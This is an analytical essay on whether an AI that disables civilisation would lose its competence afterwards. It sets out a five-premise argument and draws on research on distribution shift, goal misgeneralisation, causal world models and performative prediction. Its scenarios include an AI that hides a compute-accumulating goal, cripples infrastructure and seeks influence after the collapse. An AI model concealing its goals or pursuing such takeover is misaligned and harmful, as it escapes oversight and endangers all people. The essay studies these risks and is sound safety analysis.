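# Would an AI that disrupts civilisation lose its own competence in the aftermath?

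## The argument and its premises

Most writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is about whether an AI system could disable human civilisation, and whether people could stop it. A narrower question is whether the system would still be competent if it succeeded. Its attack would leave it in a world very unlike the one in which it learned to act, and some people argue that its skills would work badly there, perhaps so badly that it would never reach its goals.

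A hypothetical AI system runs purchasing, logistics and engineering for a large industrial company. Its real aim, which nobody at the company has noticed, is to accumulate as much computing capacity as possible. It is very good at this, forecasting prices, writing software, negotiating contracts and persuading managers to build data centres. One day it takes an action that knocks out governments, banks and communications across most of the world. Six weeks later, a cooling pump fails at one of its sites. Before the disruption, the system would have found a supplier, agreed a price and tracked the delivery. Now the supplier has gone, money buys nothing, and the system's estimate of a delivery time is based on millions of examples from a road network that had fuel, drivers and police. Is this a serious problem for the system, or a minor one that it will solve the same day?

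A drastic act is an action by which an AI system quickly disables large parts of human civilisation. The aftermath is the months and years that follow, in which the system must still act to reach its goals. Drastic acts are already a familiar concern. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer, includes a rogue AI that cripples infrastructure with a massive cyberattack among the feared cases. The aftermath gets much less attention. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy, models sudden loss of control as a chain from a hazard (a superintelligent AI) through an event to a consequence (human extinction). The AI in that model has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans, but the model ends at the consequence and doesn't cover what the AI has to do afterwards.

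### Misalignment, distribution shift and world models

Alignment, in the plain definition of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), is about ensuring that AI systems do what people want and go on doing it as they become more capable. A misaligned system has goals that depart from what people intended. The word covers an enormous range. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a system which set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already count, and that an argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger sense. At the far end it has the case of a system that gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because mass trials are the fastest way to find a cure. (That system would presumably soon run short of the nurses, chemists and laboratories that its trials require, which is the present question in miniature.)

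*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that misalignment can arise in at least two ways. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what the designers intended. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns from limited data a goal that looks right during training but proves wrong once the system is in use.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations in its training, together with how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system now meets, and a situation that was rare or absent in training is off-distribution. One commenter under the forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* gives the example of a factory robot that drops a part, goes after it and opens the emergency exit. Its cameras now show daylight, open sky and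 buildings in the background, none of which appeared in its training. The commenter proposes software that detects the mismatch and brings the robot to a controlled stop. Someone objected in a reply that this requires reliable detection of off-distribution cases, and that it is hard to say what counts as one.

The robot opened the door itself, so the change is a self-induced shift, a distribution shift caused by the system's own actions. A drastic act would be a self-induced shift on the largest scale. A controlled stop would be of little use to a system that still had goals to reach in the aftermath.

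A world model is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions. It may be a separate simulator or be implicit in the network that chooses the actions. In the pump case, the world model includes the expected delivery time.

Alignment researchers usually worry about what distribution shift does to goals. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, treats it as one of two essential causes of misalignment. In the frightening case, an AI's goals fail to carry over to a new environment but its skills carry over intact. The argument about the aftermath is that distribution shift can undermine the skills too. Competence here means the ability to bring about intended results in a given environment, so an AI could lose competence without forgetting anything, just as a sailor's skills are of little use in a desert.

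### Five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The system's competence fits a world with a working civilisation.
2. A drastic act changes that world in the respects on which the competence relies.
3. In the changed world the system's predictions and plans fail badly.
4. The system cannot relearn before the failure is beyond repair.
5. The system does not foresee this and prepare or hold back.

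Premise 1 is easier to doubt than it looks. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, supposes that training gives a system a broad understanding of the world that it can apply to novel problems. If so, the system's habits about suppliers and lorries are a small addition to a more durable understanding, and losing them would reduce its competence only slightly.

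Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Even if a system is shaped entirely by its training, most of what it learned could remain true after a drastic act. Premise 2 holds only to the extent that the system's abilities depend on people, institutions and the flow of goods, because a drastic act changes these but not gravity, chemistry or arithmetic.

In premise 3, predicting "badly" has to mean making errors that defeat the plan. Any agent predicts less well in an unfamiliar place, but an error such as a delivery estimate that is wrong by a week only slows a plan down.

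Premise 4 is that the system will fail beyond repair before it learns enough to get by in the aftermath. If $T_L$ is the time it needs to learn enough and $T_F$ is the time until that failure, the premise is $T_L > T_F$. A system can prepare by stockpiling spare parts, which lengthens $T_F$, and by practising before the act, which shortens $T_L$. Both undermine premise 4, so premise 5 has to rule out preparation as well as restraint.

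Many readers will object to premise 5 on the grounds that a system clever enough to topple civilisation is clever enough to think about the following month. The objection has some force, but how much depends on whether we can expect the AI to find some way to cope in the aftermath when nobody can say which. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the difficulty of saying what a more capable system will do, and gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which one could expect to win without knowing its moves. Chess is an imperfect guide here because its rules stay the same throughout a game, whereas premise 2 claims that the AI's conditions change. The same uncertainty also weakens the case for premise 5, since failing to think of a fix for the pump is not enough reason to be confident that none exists.

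### Two conclusions from the same premises

If all five premises are true, the system acts, loses its competence and fails to reach its goals (the self-limitation reading). If the first four are true but premise 5 is false, one can instead conclude that the system foresees its loss of competence and so does not act (the deterrence reading).

The self-limitation and deterrence readings are mutually exclusive, though they are easily mistaken for cumulative reassurance. An AI cannot both be deterred by the aftermath and bring it about through failing to foresee it. If, for illustration, each premise has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the first four together have a probability of about 0.41. Premise 5 then splits that figure into about 0.33 for self-limitation and at most 0.08 for deterrence. Greater confidence in the system's foresight moves probability from self-limitation to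 deterrence without raising the total, while greater doubt about any of the first four premises lowers the probability of both.

The words "at most" are needed because a system that foresees trouble might not hold back. It could prepare first and act later, in which case foresight only delays the act. Or its goal might be complete once it has acted, so that it loses nothing by being helpless afterwards. Deterrence also depends on what the system believes, so a system that wrongly expected to fail in the aftermath would hold back even if premises 1 to 4 were false.

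Neither reading implies that people survive. This is clearest for self-limitation, because the drastic act has already happened. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break catastrophe into steps: the hazard, its real-world effects, their spread, the failure of intervention, and the failure of preservation or recovery. They insist that each step needs its own argument. Once the damage has spread, the later steps can follow whether or not the AI still works. If the AI fails in the tenth week, people may no longer be able to restart what it stopped. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists a similar case as a separate failure mode, in which an AI that has taken over, and that people can no longer correct, stops functioning.

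The distinction between succeeding and doing harm also helps in interpreting a result from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, roughly one that scores outcomes, provably tends to produce catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The danger under these conditions comes from extraordinary competence. Someone who holds the self-limitation reading can accept this about the catastrophic act and doubt only that the competence outlasts it. But by then the loss of competence comes too late to prevent the harm, and the result that random behaviour is safe covers only a world that is still intact.

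Deterrence is the less harmful outcome because the drastic act never takes place, but it removes only one route to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse from permanent human disempowerment, a lasting loss of meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. They note that disempowerment could grow out of delegation and dependence, without an acute disaster, while everyone stays alive and prosperous. Needing civilisation might stop an AI from wrecking it, but that need alone would give the AI no reason to leave people in charge.

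### Three different losses

The pump can go wrong for the system in three ways, which people tend to conflate when they talk about an AI "failing" after a catastrophe.

The system's skills may no longer fit the world after the disruption. It would then send orders to firms that have dissolved, offer payment in a currency nobody takes, and schedule repairs around deliveries that will not come. Its forecasts would be wrong, even if they were as fluent as before.

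The system may also fail to learn new skills. For example, a group of survivors forty miles away might have a suitable pump and be willing to trade it. The system would have to bargain with frightened people who have good reason to distrust it, which it has never done before. It might try, fail, and not improve fast enough to succeed.

The AI may instead lose electricity, hardware and labour. If a cooling pump breaks and nobody is there to replace it, the site overheats and the chips stop, even if the AI understands the situation perfectly.

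Only misfitting skills and failed learning are losses of competence in the strict sense. Premises 1 to 3 concern misfitting skills, and premise 4 concerns failed learning. The loss of electricity, hardware and labour is a loss of means. No premise states it, but it enters premise 4 indirectly, because how long the chips keep running sets an upper limit on $T_F$.

Keeping the losses separate matters because they involve different evidence and different remedies. Experiments on prediction and adaptation are evidence about skills and learning, but not about how long a power station runs unattended. A self-sufficient AI, meaning AI joined to machines that can maintain and expand it without human labour, would by definition escape the loss of labour, but it might still predict the behaviour of survivors or other AI systems very poorly. One loss can also worsen another. A system that misjudges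 its maintenance needs will lose hardware sooner, which leaves it less computing power for learning.

### Earlier statements

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is the nearest earlier statement of the argument. Its second scenario imagines a society that relies on automated systems for much of its running, some of which seek influence for its own sake. A local shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, makes a few of these systems fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems further from their training distribution, and those fail too. Christiano adds that frightened people would also fail, since "many things start breaking as you move off distribution, not just ML" (machine learning).

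That is close to premises 2 and 3, applied to automation in general. Christiano nevertheless draws the opposite conclusion about the systems that matter most. In his account, people are left after the collapse facing powerful influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to get rid of. The essay describes these systems from the start as understanding the world in detail and adapting their behaviour to reach specific goals, which amounts to assuming that premise 4 is false. It gives no separate argument that they would escape the cascade. The systems foresee the aftermath but are not deterred by it. They stop cooperating because, once recovery is impossible, influence after the catastrophe is worth more to them than good standing before it.

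The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in *The bullseye framework* (30 May 2023) that early artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be full of defects, especially at tasks outside its intended purpose. This supports something like premise 1, but the defects would exist before any drastic act and would tend to spoil the attempt. A later titotal post, as summarised in *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (Grilo, 2024), adds that a foolish AI might attack too soon, which is one way for premise 5 to be true. Jeffrey Heninger, in a post for the research group AI Impacts from around May 2023, argued that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too, mainly because it would lose electricity, hardware and labour.

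The numbered form is a reconstruction, since none of these authors puts all five premises together and no earlier text that does so has been found. They offer the least support for premise 4. Heninger remarks that particular skills are hard to learn even for someone with capable hands, but none of them estimates how long a capable system would need to learn them.

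## Whether competence is tied to the world it was learned in

Premise 1 is that the system's competence fits a world with a working civilisation. Whether that is true depends partly on what competence means. A system can be competent because it already has the skills it needs in its surroundings, or because it quickly picks up skills it lacks. The AI in the pump case clearly has skills that depend on suppliers and roads. If it also learns fast in unfamiliar places, premise 1 could be true of those skills and still matter very little.

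### Skill and the ability to gain it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that chooses actions. They contrast the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Their formal measure is

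$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

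Suppose there are only two environments, a world with a working civilisation and the aftermath. A specialist can expect a reward of 0.9 in the working world and 0.1 in the aftermath, and a generalist can expect 0.6 and 0.5. If the aftermath takes two more bits to describe, the working world gets four times its weight. If the working world takes two more bits, the weights are the other way round. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, the scores are:

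| | Working world 0.8, aftermath 0.2 | Working world 0.2, aftermath 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Generalist | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The two agents swap rank although neither has changed. (Strictly, Legg and Hutter would treat a world that works until the agent wrecks it as a single environment. Splitting it in two just makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) The choice of weights is contested. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as the reason for weighting them this way. The weights hardly matter for premise 1, because after a drastic act the system is only in the aftermath, where it could score 0.1 despite an excellent average.

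The measure does reward learning, since $V_\mu^\pi$ counts reward from the first action onwards and a slow learner collects little while it learns. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude agent that only keeps a table of which actions have paid off. They remark that solving a hard problem at once depends on experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of solutions. They see intelligence as how quickly an agent adapts, which is closely related to $T_L$, the time the system needs to learn enough to get by.

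Their paper also gives an example of intelligence without success. A man points to one banknote after another and asks "Yes or No?", and each time you answer "Yes" he hands you the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible person would say "Yes" again, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots you for that answer. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might have said "No" and survived. A long run of success in a functioning civilisation could mislead an AI system in the same way if the system's own action ended the conditions behind that success.

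François Chollet, an AI researcher, separates skill from intelligence more sharply. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. He calls skill "merely the output". Two AI systems might be equally good at purchasing, one after ten million transactions and the other after a thousand. Their records in the working world would look the same, but the second would probably relearn purchasing much faster in the aftermath. So a system's present skill is poor evidence about $T_L$. Efficiency is harder to test than skill. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, including the interactive ARC-AGI-3, are designed to test it, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark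 may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* comes much closer to premise 1. In it, Chollet argues against the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent. In the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he claims that intelligence is "situational", that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that human intelligence is mostly held outside the brain, in civilisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

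If Chollet is right, a system that wrecked civilisation would also wreck part of its own intelligence. That is probably only partly true. How much intelligence depends on its situation varies, as Kasparov and Deep Blue illustrate. Also, much of what civilisation stores outside people's heads is text, and a system that has learned from that text would keep what it learned even if it lost access to the text.

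### What an agent must know to cope with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concludes that an agent that copes well with many different distribution shifts must have learned a model of cause and effect.

They model the world as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable's value given its causes. The agent makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. A shift is an intervention on the variables, such as forcing "road" to take the value "closed", or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot practise under it. Its regret, $\delta$, is the gap between the best expected utility available and the expected utility it achieves. They also assume that the decision does not influence the variables that determine utility, and that the best decision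 depends on the state of the world.

Under these assumptions, and for almost all such problems, an observer who knows the utility function can reconstruct the causal model just from what an optimal agent decides under every mixture of shifts. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to $\delta$.

The proof finds the mix of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must keep a site running or shut it down while a replacement pump is on order. Running is worth 1 if the pump arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and shutting down is worth 0.4 either way. Let $p$ be the probability that the pump arrives when the road is open. An observer arranges for the road to be forced open with probability $q$ and for the delivery to be blocked otherwise. Running is then worth $qp$, so an optimal agent switches to running at $q =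 0.4/p$. If it switches at $q = 0.5$, then $p = 0.8$.

The observer repeats this with the road forced closed and a guaranteed delivery as the alternative. If $p'$ is the probability of delivery on a closed road, running is worth $qp' + (1-q)$, and a switch at $q = 2/3$ gives $p' = 0.1$. Since 0.8 and 0.1 differ, the road must affect the delivery. An agent that had this causal relation wrong would switch at the wrong point and lose utility under some mixture, so an agent that does well under every mixture must have it right.

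Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to find good decisions under any intervention on its variables, and that small errors in the model cause proportionately small regret. This counts against premise 1, because a system with an accurate causal model of the economy could set "banks" to closed and "roads" to blocked and work out the consequences without having seen either.

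But the theorem assumes an agent that copes with shifts and derives what that agent knows. It doesn't show that any particular AI copes, and an agent cannot learn causal relations that its training data leave undetermined. The theorem also doesn't cover shifts that change the set of variables. A closed bank is a familiar variable with an unusual value, but a group of survivors' rules for choosing trading partners might not correspond to anything in the AI's model. The theorem further assumes that the agent's decisions leave the relevant parts of the world unchanged, whereas disrupting civilisation would change them. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that change the world, and the survey *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that makes this extension.

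Would success in the working world at least show that a system has the causal knowledge it needs? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give reasons for doubt. They studied agents that face new goals in an unchanged world, such as a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If an agent can handle goals with up to $n$ successive steps, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, then its choices determine a world model. For an event with true probability $P$, the error in the model's estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

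$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 0.1 for an event of probability 0.5. For an event of probability 0.01, it is about 0.02, twice the probability. The theorem therefore allows an agent to be very good at long tasks and badly wrong about rare events, and a drastic act could make those events common.

Two assumptions of the 2025 theorem fit the aftermath especially poorly. The probabilities must stay constant over time, and every state of the world must be reachable from every other, which rules out an irreversible collapse. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world.

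Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. In a working economy, card payments clear and lorries run at the same time. A purchasing system can do its job without information about whether the lorries depend on the payments or both depend on the electricity grid. Once the payments stop, it needs that information to predict whether anything will arrive. They add that a system that cannot model its surroundings well enough in advance will have to learn as it acts, at a pace limited by how fast it can interact with the world.

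### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

An agent's goals can fail in a shift even when its skill survives. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

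They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. In a variant of the experiment, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

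In CoinRun, the experimenters moved the coin but left the jumping, the enemies and the obstacles as they were. I think this design supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that skills are robust and goals are not, which CoinRun is sometimes taken to support.

The levels varied in layout throughout training, so the agent had to learn skills that worked in many layouts, but it never had to tell the coin from the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the goal generalised far better. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

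An AI trained in the present world nearly always encounters a working civilisation, much as the CoinRun agent nearly always found the coin at the end of the level. The AI's training does include accounts of wars, famines and blackouts, which might have the same effect as the 2% of levels where the coin was placed at random. But the CoinRun agent played those levels, whereas the AI would mostly have read about disasters.

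In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares makes the much more general claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI begins to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while the good behaviour its developers instilled fails. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and that these lessons have a simple underlying logic, so training keeps pushing systems towards them. In his view, a system's aims can vary freely, and nothing comparable pushes them towards the aims people want. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection for reproduction produced people who were capable enough to land on the moon but who also invented condoms to avoid reproducing.

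If Soares is right, premise 1 looks weaker. But he is comparing capabilities with alignment, and capabilities could generalise much further than alignment without generalising far enough to keep a data centre running in the aftermath. The lessons he has in mind would help a system notice that its delivery estimates had become worthless, but would not give it better ones.

The AI researcher Beren (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues instead that capability is more fragile than alignment. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. Young children, for example, know what they want long before they can get it. An agent unsure about values can also play safe by assuming the worst, but an agent unsure how the world works still has to explore it.

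There is some recent evidence that good behaviour can carry over to situations unlike those in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model beat a comparison model, trained with the same computing power, on 44 of 53 alignment tests unlike its training. All the tests took place in an intact world, so they are more relevant to Soares's comparison than to the aftermath.

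Christiano remarks that many things break off-distribution, so skills and goals might also fail together. The AI would then be bad at pursuing its aims, and those aims would have changed, so it would be unclear what counted as success. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI is and how closely people supervise it. In the aftermath there would be little supervision to correct either failure.

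### Stranded explorers

Soares's moon landing example is poor support for the view that intelligence carries over by itself, because the astronauts depended on an industrial civilisation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of capable people who lacked the knowledge their surroundings demanded. OpenEvo's teaching page *Lost explorers* describes this pattern in nineteenth-century European and American expeditions, whose members died of hunger, thirst, exposure or disease in places where other people had lived for thousands of years.

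Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a clover-like plant, after preparing it to remove an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1). According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the explorers ate it raw and developed beriberi, which is caused by thiamine deficiency. A third man, John King, survived, and a relief party found him living with the Yandruwandha.

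John Franklin's Arctic expedition had young, healthy men and the latest European equipment. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, summarises Henrich's argument that they failed in three years to learn what the Inuit knew about hunting seals, finding fresh water and heating snow houses because those skills are too complex to work out in one lifetime. Henrich also holds that cultures learn to make plants such as nardoo or cassava safe through long trial and error, and that nobody works out the methods alone.

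These cases support premise 1 and suggest that $T_L$ can be long even for intelligent, highly motivated learners. A case in the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* is different. Hungry people fell ill from cassava because they could not wait long enough to process it fully. Their lack of time was a loss of means, which more knowledge would not have fixed.

The comparison with an AI is imperfect. Burke and Wills had never learned how to prepare nardoo, but an AI trained on a large body of text may well have read about it. It may also have read a great deal about engineering, though not the unwritten know-how of industry. Henrich's examples are also selected disasters, so they don't show how often stranded people manage to survive. In other ways the AI would be worse off. The explorers had entered stable environments that other people had already mastered, and King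 lived because he could join those people. Nobody would have thousands of years' experience of the aftermath, and the people who learned most about living in it would be survivors of the AI's own attack.

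## How much a collapse would change what the system relies on

Premise 2 is that a drastic act changes the features of the world that the system's competence relies on. Such an act would change a great deal, but it would make the system's predictions wrong only if it changed those features. Even a small change to them can ruin the predictions.

### Which situations occur, and how the world responds

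Suppose an AI runs a freight network: it forecasts demand, quotes prices, plans routes and assigns lorries to loads. A snowy week brings more icy roads than usual, but lorries behave on ice as they always did, so only the mix of situations has changed. If customers stop paying for what they order, the orders look the same as before but lead to different outcomes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) sets out the standard terms for changes in what a system relies on. If $x$ is what the system observes and $y$ is the outcome it predicts, covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, the frequency of different situations, and concept shift is a change in $P(y|x)$, the outcomes that follow from a given situation. If icy roads become more common, which is a covariate shift, a system that already has the right rule for them suffers little damage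 because it just uses the rule more often. Under concept shift, the rule is out of date because icy roads no longer lead to the same outcomes.

The speed of the change also matters. During a gradual shift, a system can keep retraining on recent data, most of which are still roughly right, but after a sudden one, nearly all its data predate the change and it has very little to replace them with. The Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* gives an example from February 2020, when products related to COVID-19 filled the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries in less than a week. A drastic act is sudden by definition, and its aftermath would probably keep changing for months.

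### When the system causes the shift

Krueger and colleagues studied self-induced shift, but they feared almost the reverse of premise 2, that a system would change the world to make it easier to predict. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning its readers' tastes, or by driving away the readers whose tastes are hard to learn.

They built a toy simulation of this. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article makes that type of user more interested in similar ones, which is concept shift. Users who like the top article become more likely to return and the others less likely, which is covariate shift. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn in parallel and copies of the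 best performers replace the worst fifth every ten steps.

Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed users' interests and the user base faster, and changed those interests more overall. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so only a fairly strong learner seems able to exploit the opportunity. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

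The simulation was built to contain self-induced shift, so it is evidence about what increases the shift, not how common it is. Still, it counts against the assumption that a self-induced shift must hurt the system that causes it. An AI planning a drastic act might choose one that leaves a world it can predict. Empty roads, for example, are easier to plan for than congested ones. However, the recommender changed its audience in hundreds of small steps and received fresh clicks after each.

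*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a system keeps retraining on data that its own predictions have altered. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank repeatedly uses its model and fits a new one to the resulting data, the process has settled when retraining returns the same model.

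Whether it settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the function that scores the model's errors, and $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of that function can change. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

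and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold.

If $\varepsilon$ is at or above the limit, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0. The freight AI could fall into the same cycle. If it announces that a depot has fuel, everyone drives there and the fuel runs out. It then announces that the depot has none, so nobody comes and the next delivery sits unused.

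The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but after a drastic act, going back to the old model would not bring back the old world. So we can't treat the act as a case of enormous $\varepsilon$ and conclude that relearning is hopeless. The theory is more useful for the aftermath, where survivors would react to whatever the AI did. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title, covers many extensions of the convergence result, which also require the world to respond in a reasonably regular way.

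Forecasts can also converge when people react strongly to them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on the forecast and partly on something the forecast cannot affect, which he calls a stable signal. Suppose a town needs one tonne of fuel, and each tonne of forecast demand makes people hoard three more. Starting from a forecast of zero, plain retraining gives forecasts of 1, 4, 13 and 40 tonnes. If the AI adds a penalty on large forecasts that divides each new one by six, the forecasts approach a third of a tonne. Actual demand is then two tonnes, so the forecast is six times too low. But if every town reacts in the same way, the forecasts are still proportional to real need. Hardt also proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to work out the strength of the reaction if it stays constant. The AI could then calculate that the town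 needs one tonne.

Hardt's result allows for familiar situations becoming much more or less common, but it doesn't cover wholly new kinds of situations, which matter a lot here.

### What a bound on error can and cannot show

A well-known theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues limits how badly a model can do in a new domain. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) states the bound and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines its terms. With a factor of one half absorbed into $d$, it is

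$$e_A(h) \le e_W(h) + d + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, $e_W$ is its error rate in the working world and $e_A$ is its error rate in the aftermath. Two models of the same class may disagree more often in one world than in the other, and $d$ is the largest such difference for any pair. It reflects how far the mix of situations has changed. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single model in the class could achieve.

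Because no model's two error rates can add up to less than $\lambda$, there is also a lower limit, $e_A(h) \ge \lambda - e_W(h)$. Suppose the freight AI's model of whether a delivery will arrive is wrong 2% of the time in the working world. Three invented cases show how the limits behave:

| | $d$ | $\lambda$ | Lowest possible error afterwards | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disruption | 10% | 5% | 3% | 17% |
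| Very different situations | 95% | 5% | 3% | 102% |
| Different responses | 10% | 50% | 48% | 62% |

In the second case the upper bound is useless, because no model can be wrong more than 100% of the time. The true error could still be 3%, so the bound doesn't predict failure. An upper bound is informative only when it is small. Only the third case guarantees that the model does badly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David making the same point, that when the joint error is large, there is no hope of getting a good model for the new domain by training only on the old one.

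Premise 2 therefore requires a large $\lambda$, which arises when the same observations have different correct answers in the two worlds. Whether they do depends partly on what the system can observe. A model whose only inputs are distance, weight and day of the week must give the same answer for the same inputs before and after a collapse. If its inputs also show whether the banks have closed, it can give different answers, and some model in its class may do well in both worlds. But data from the working world alone is not enough to identify that model.

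Evidence from deployed models also suggests that larger shifts do not reliably cause larger losses of performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that engineers monitor drift in a model's inputs even though drift correlates only weakly with loss of performance. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), a model that predicted infections caught in hospital did slightly better during the pandemic, probably because hospital precautions left a larger share of cases that were easy to identify, according to the paper.

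### A freight network after a collapse

The things a freight AI relies on fall into three groups.

| | What the AI used it for | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Left alone** | | |
| Physics and geography | Load limits, gradients, distances | The same, apart from blocked or damaged roads |
| Vehicle mechanics | Range, wear, repair schedules | The same for any lorry that still has fuel and parts |
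| Software | Route planning, scheduling | Works as before on whatever data it receives |
| **Altered** | | |
| Prices | Signs of scarcity, payment | Barter, or prices that vary from village to village |
| Demand | Deciding where to send lorries | Mostly food, fuel and medicine, with hoarding |
| Human behaviour | Expecting drivers and customers to cooperate | Fear, theft, bargaining, refusal |
| **Removed** | | |
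| Contracts | Relying on other firms' promises | No court to enforce them |
| Data feeds | Locations, stock levels, traffic | Silence from most sites |
| Staff | Driving, loading, correcting mistakes | Gone, or working for themselves |

The AI keeps a lot of valuable knowledge. It still knows which bridges can carry a loaded lorry, and its route planner is as good as ever at finding the shortest path through a given map. The trouble is that a delivery needs every group at once. Suppose it requires a passable road, a working lorry, a willing driver, an accurate stock report and a customer who keeps a promise. If each of these holds 99% of the time, independently, about 95% of deliveries succeed. If the driver, the stock report and the promise each fall to 60%, about 21% do, even though the AI knows as much about roads and engines as it did before. (That is for a single delivery, without the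 compounding error of a long plan.)

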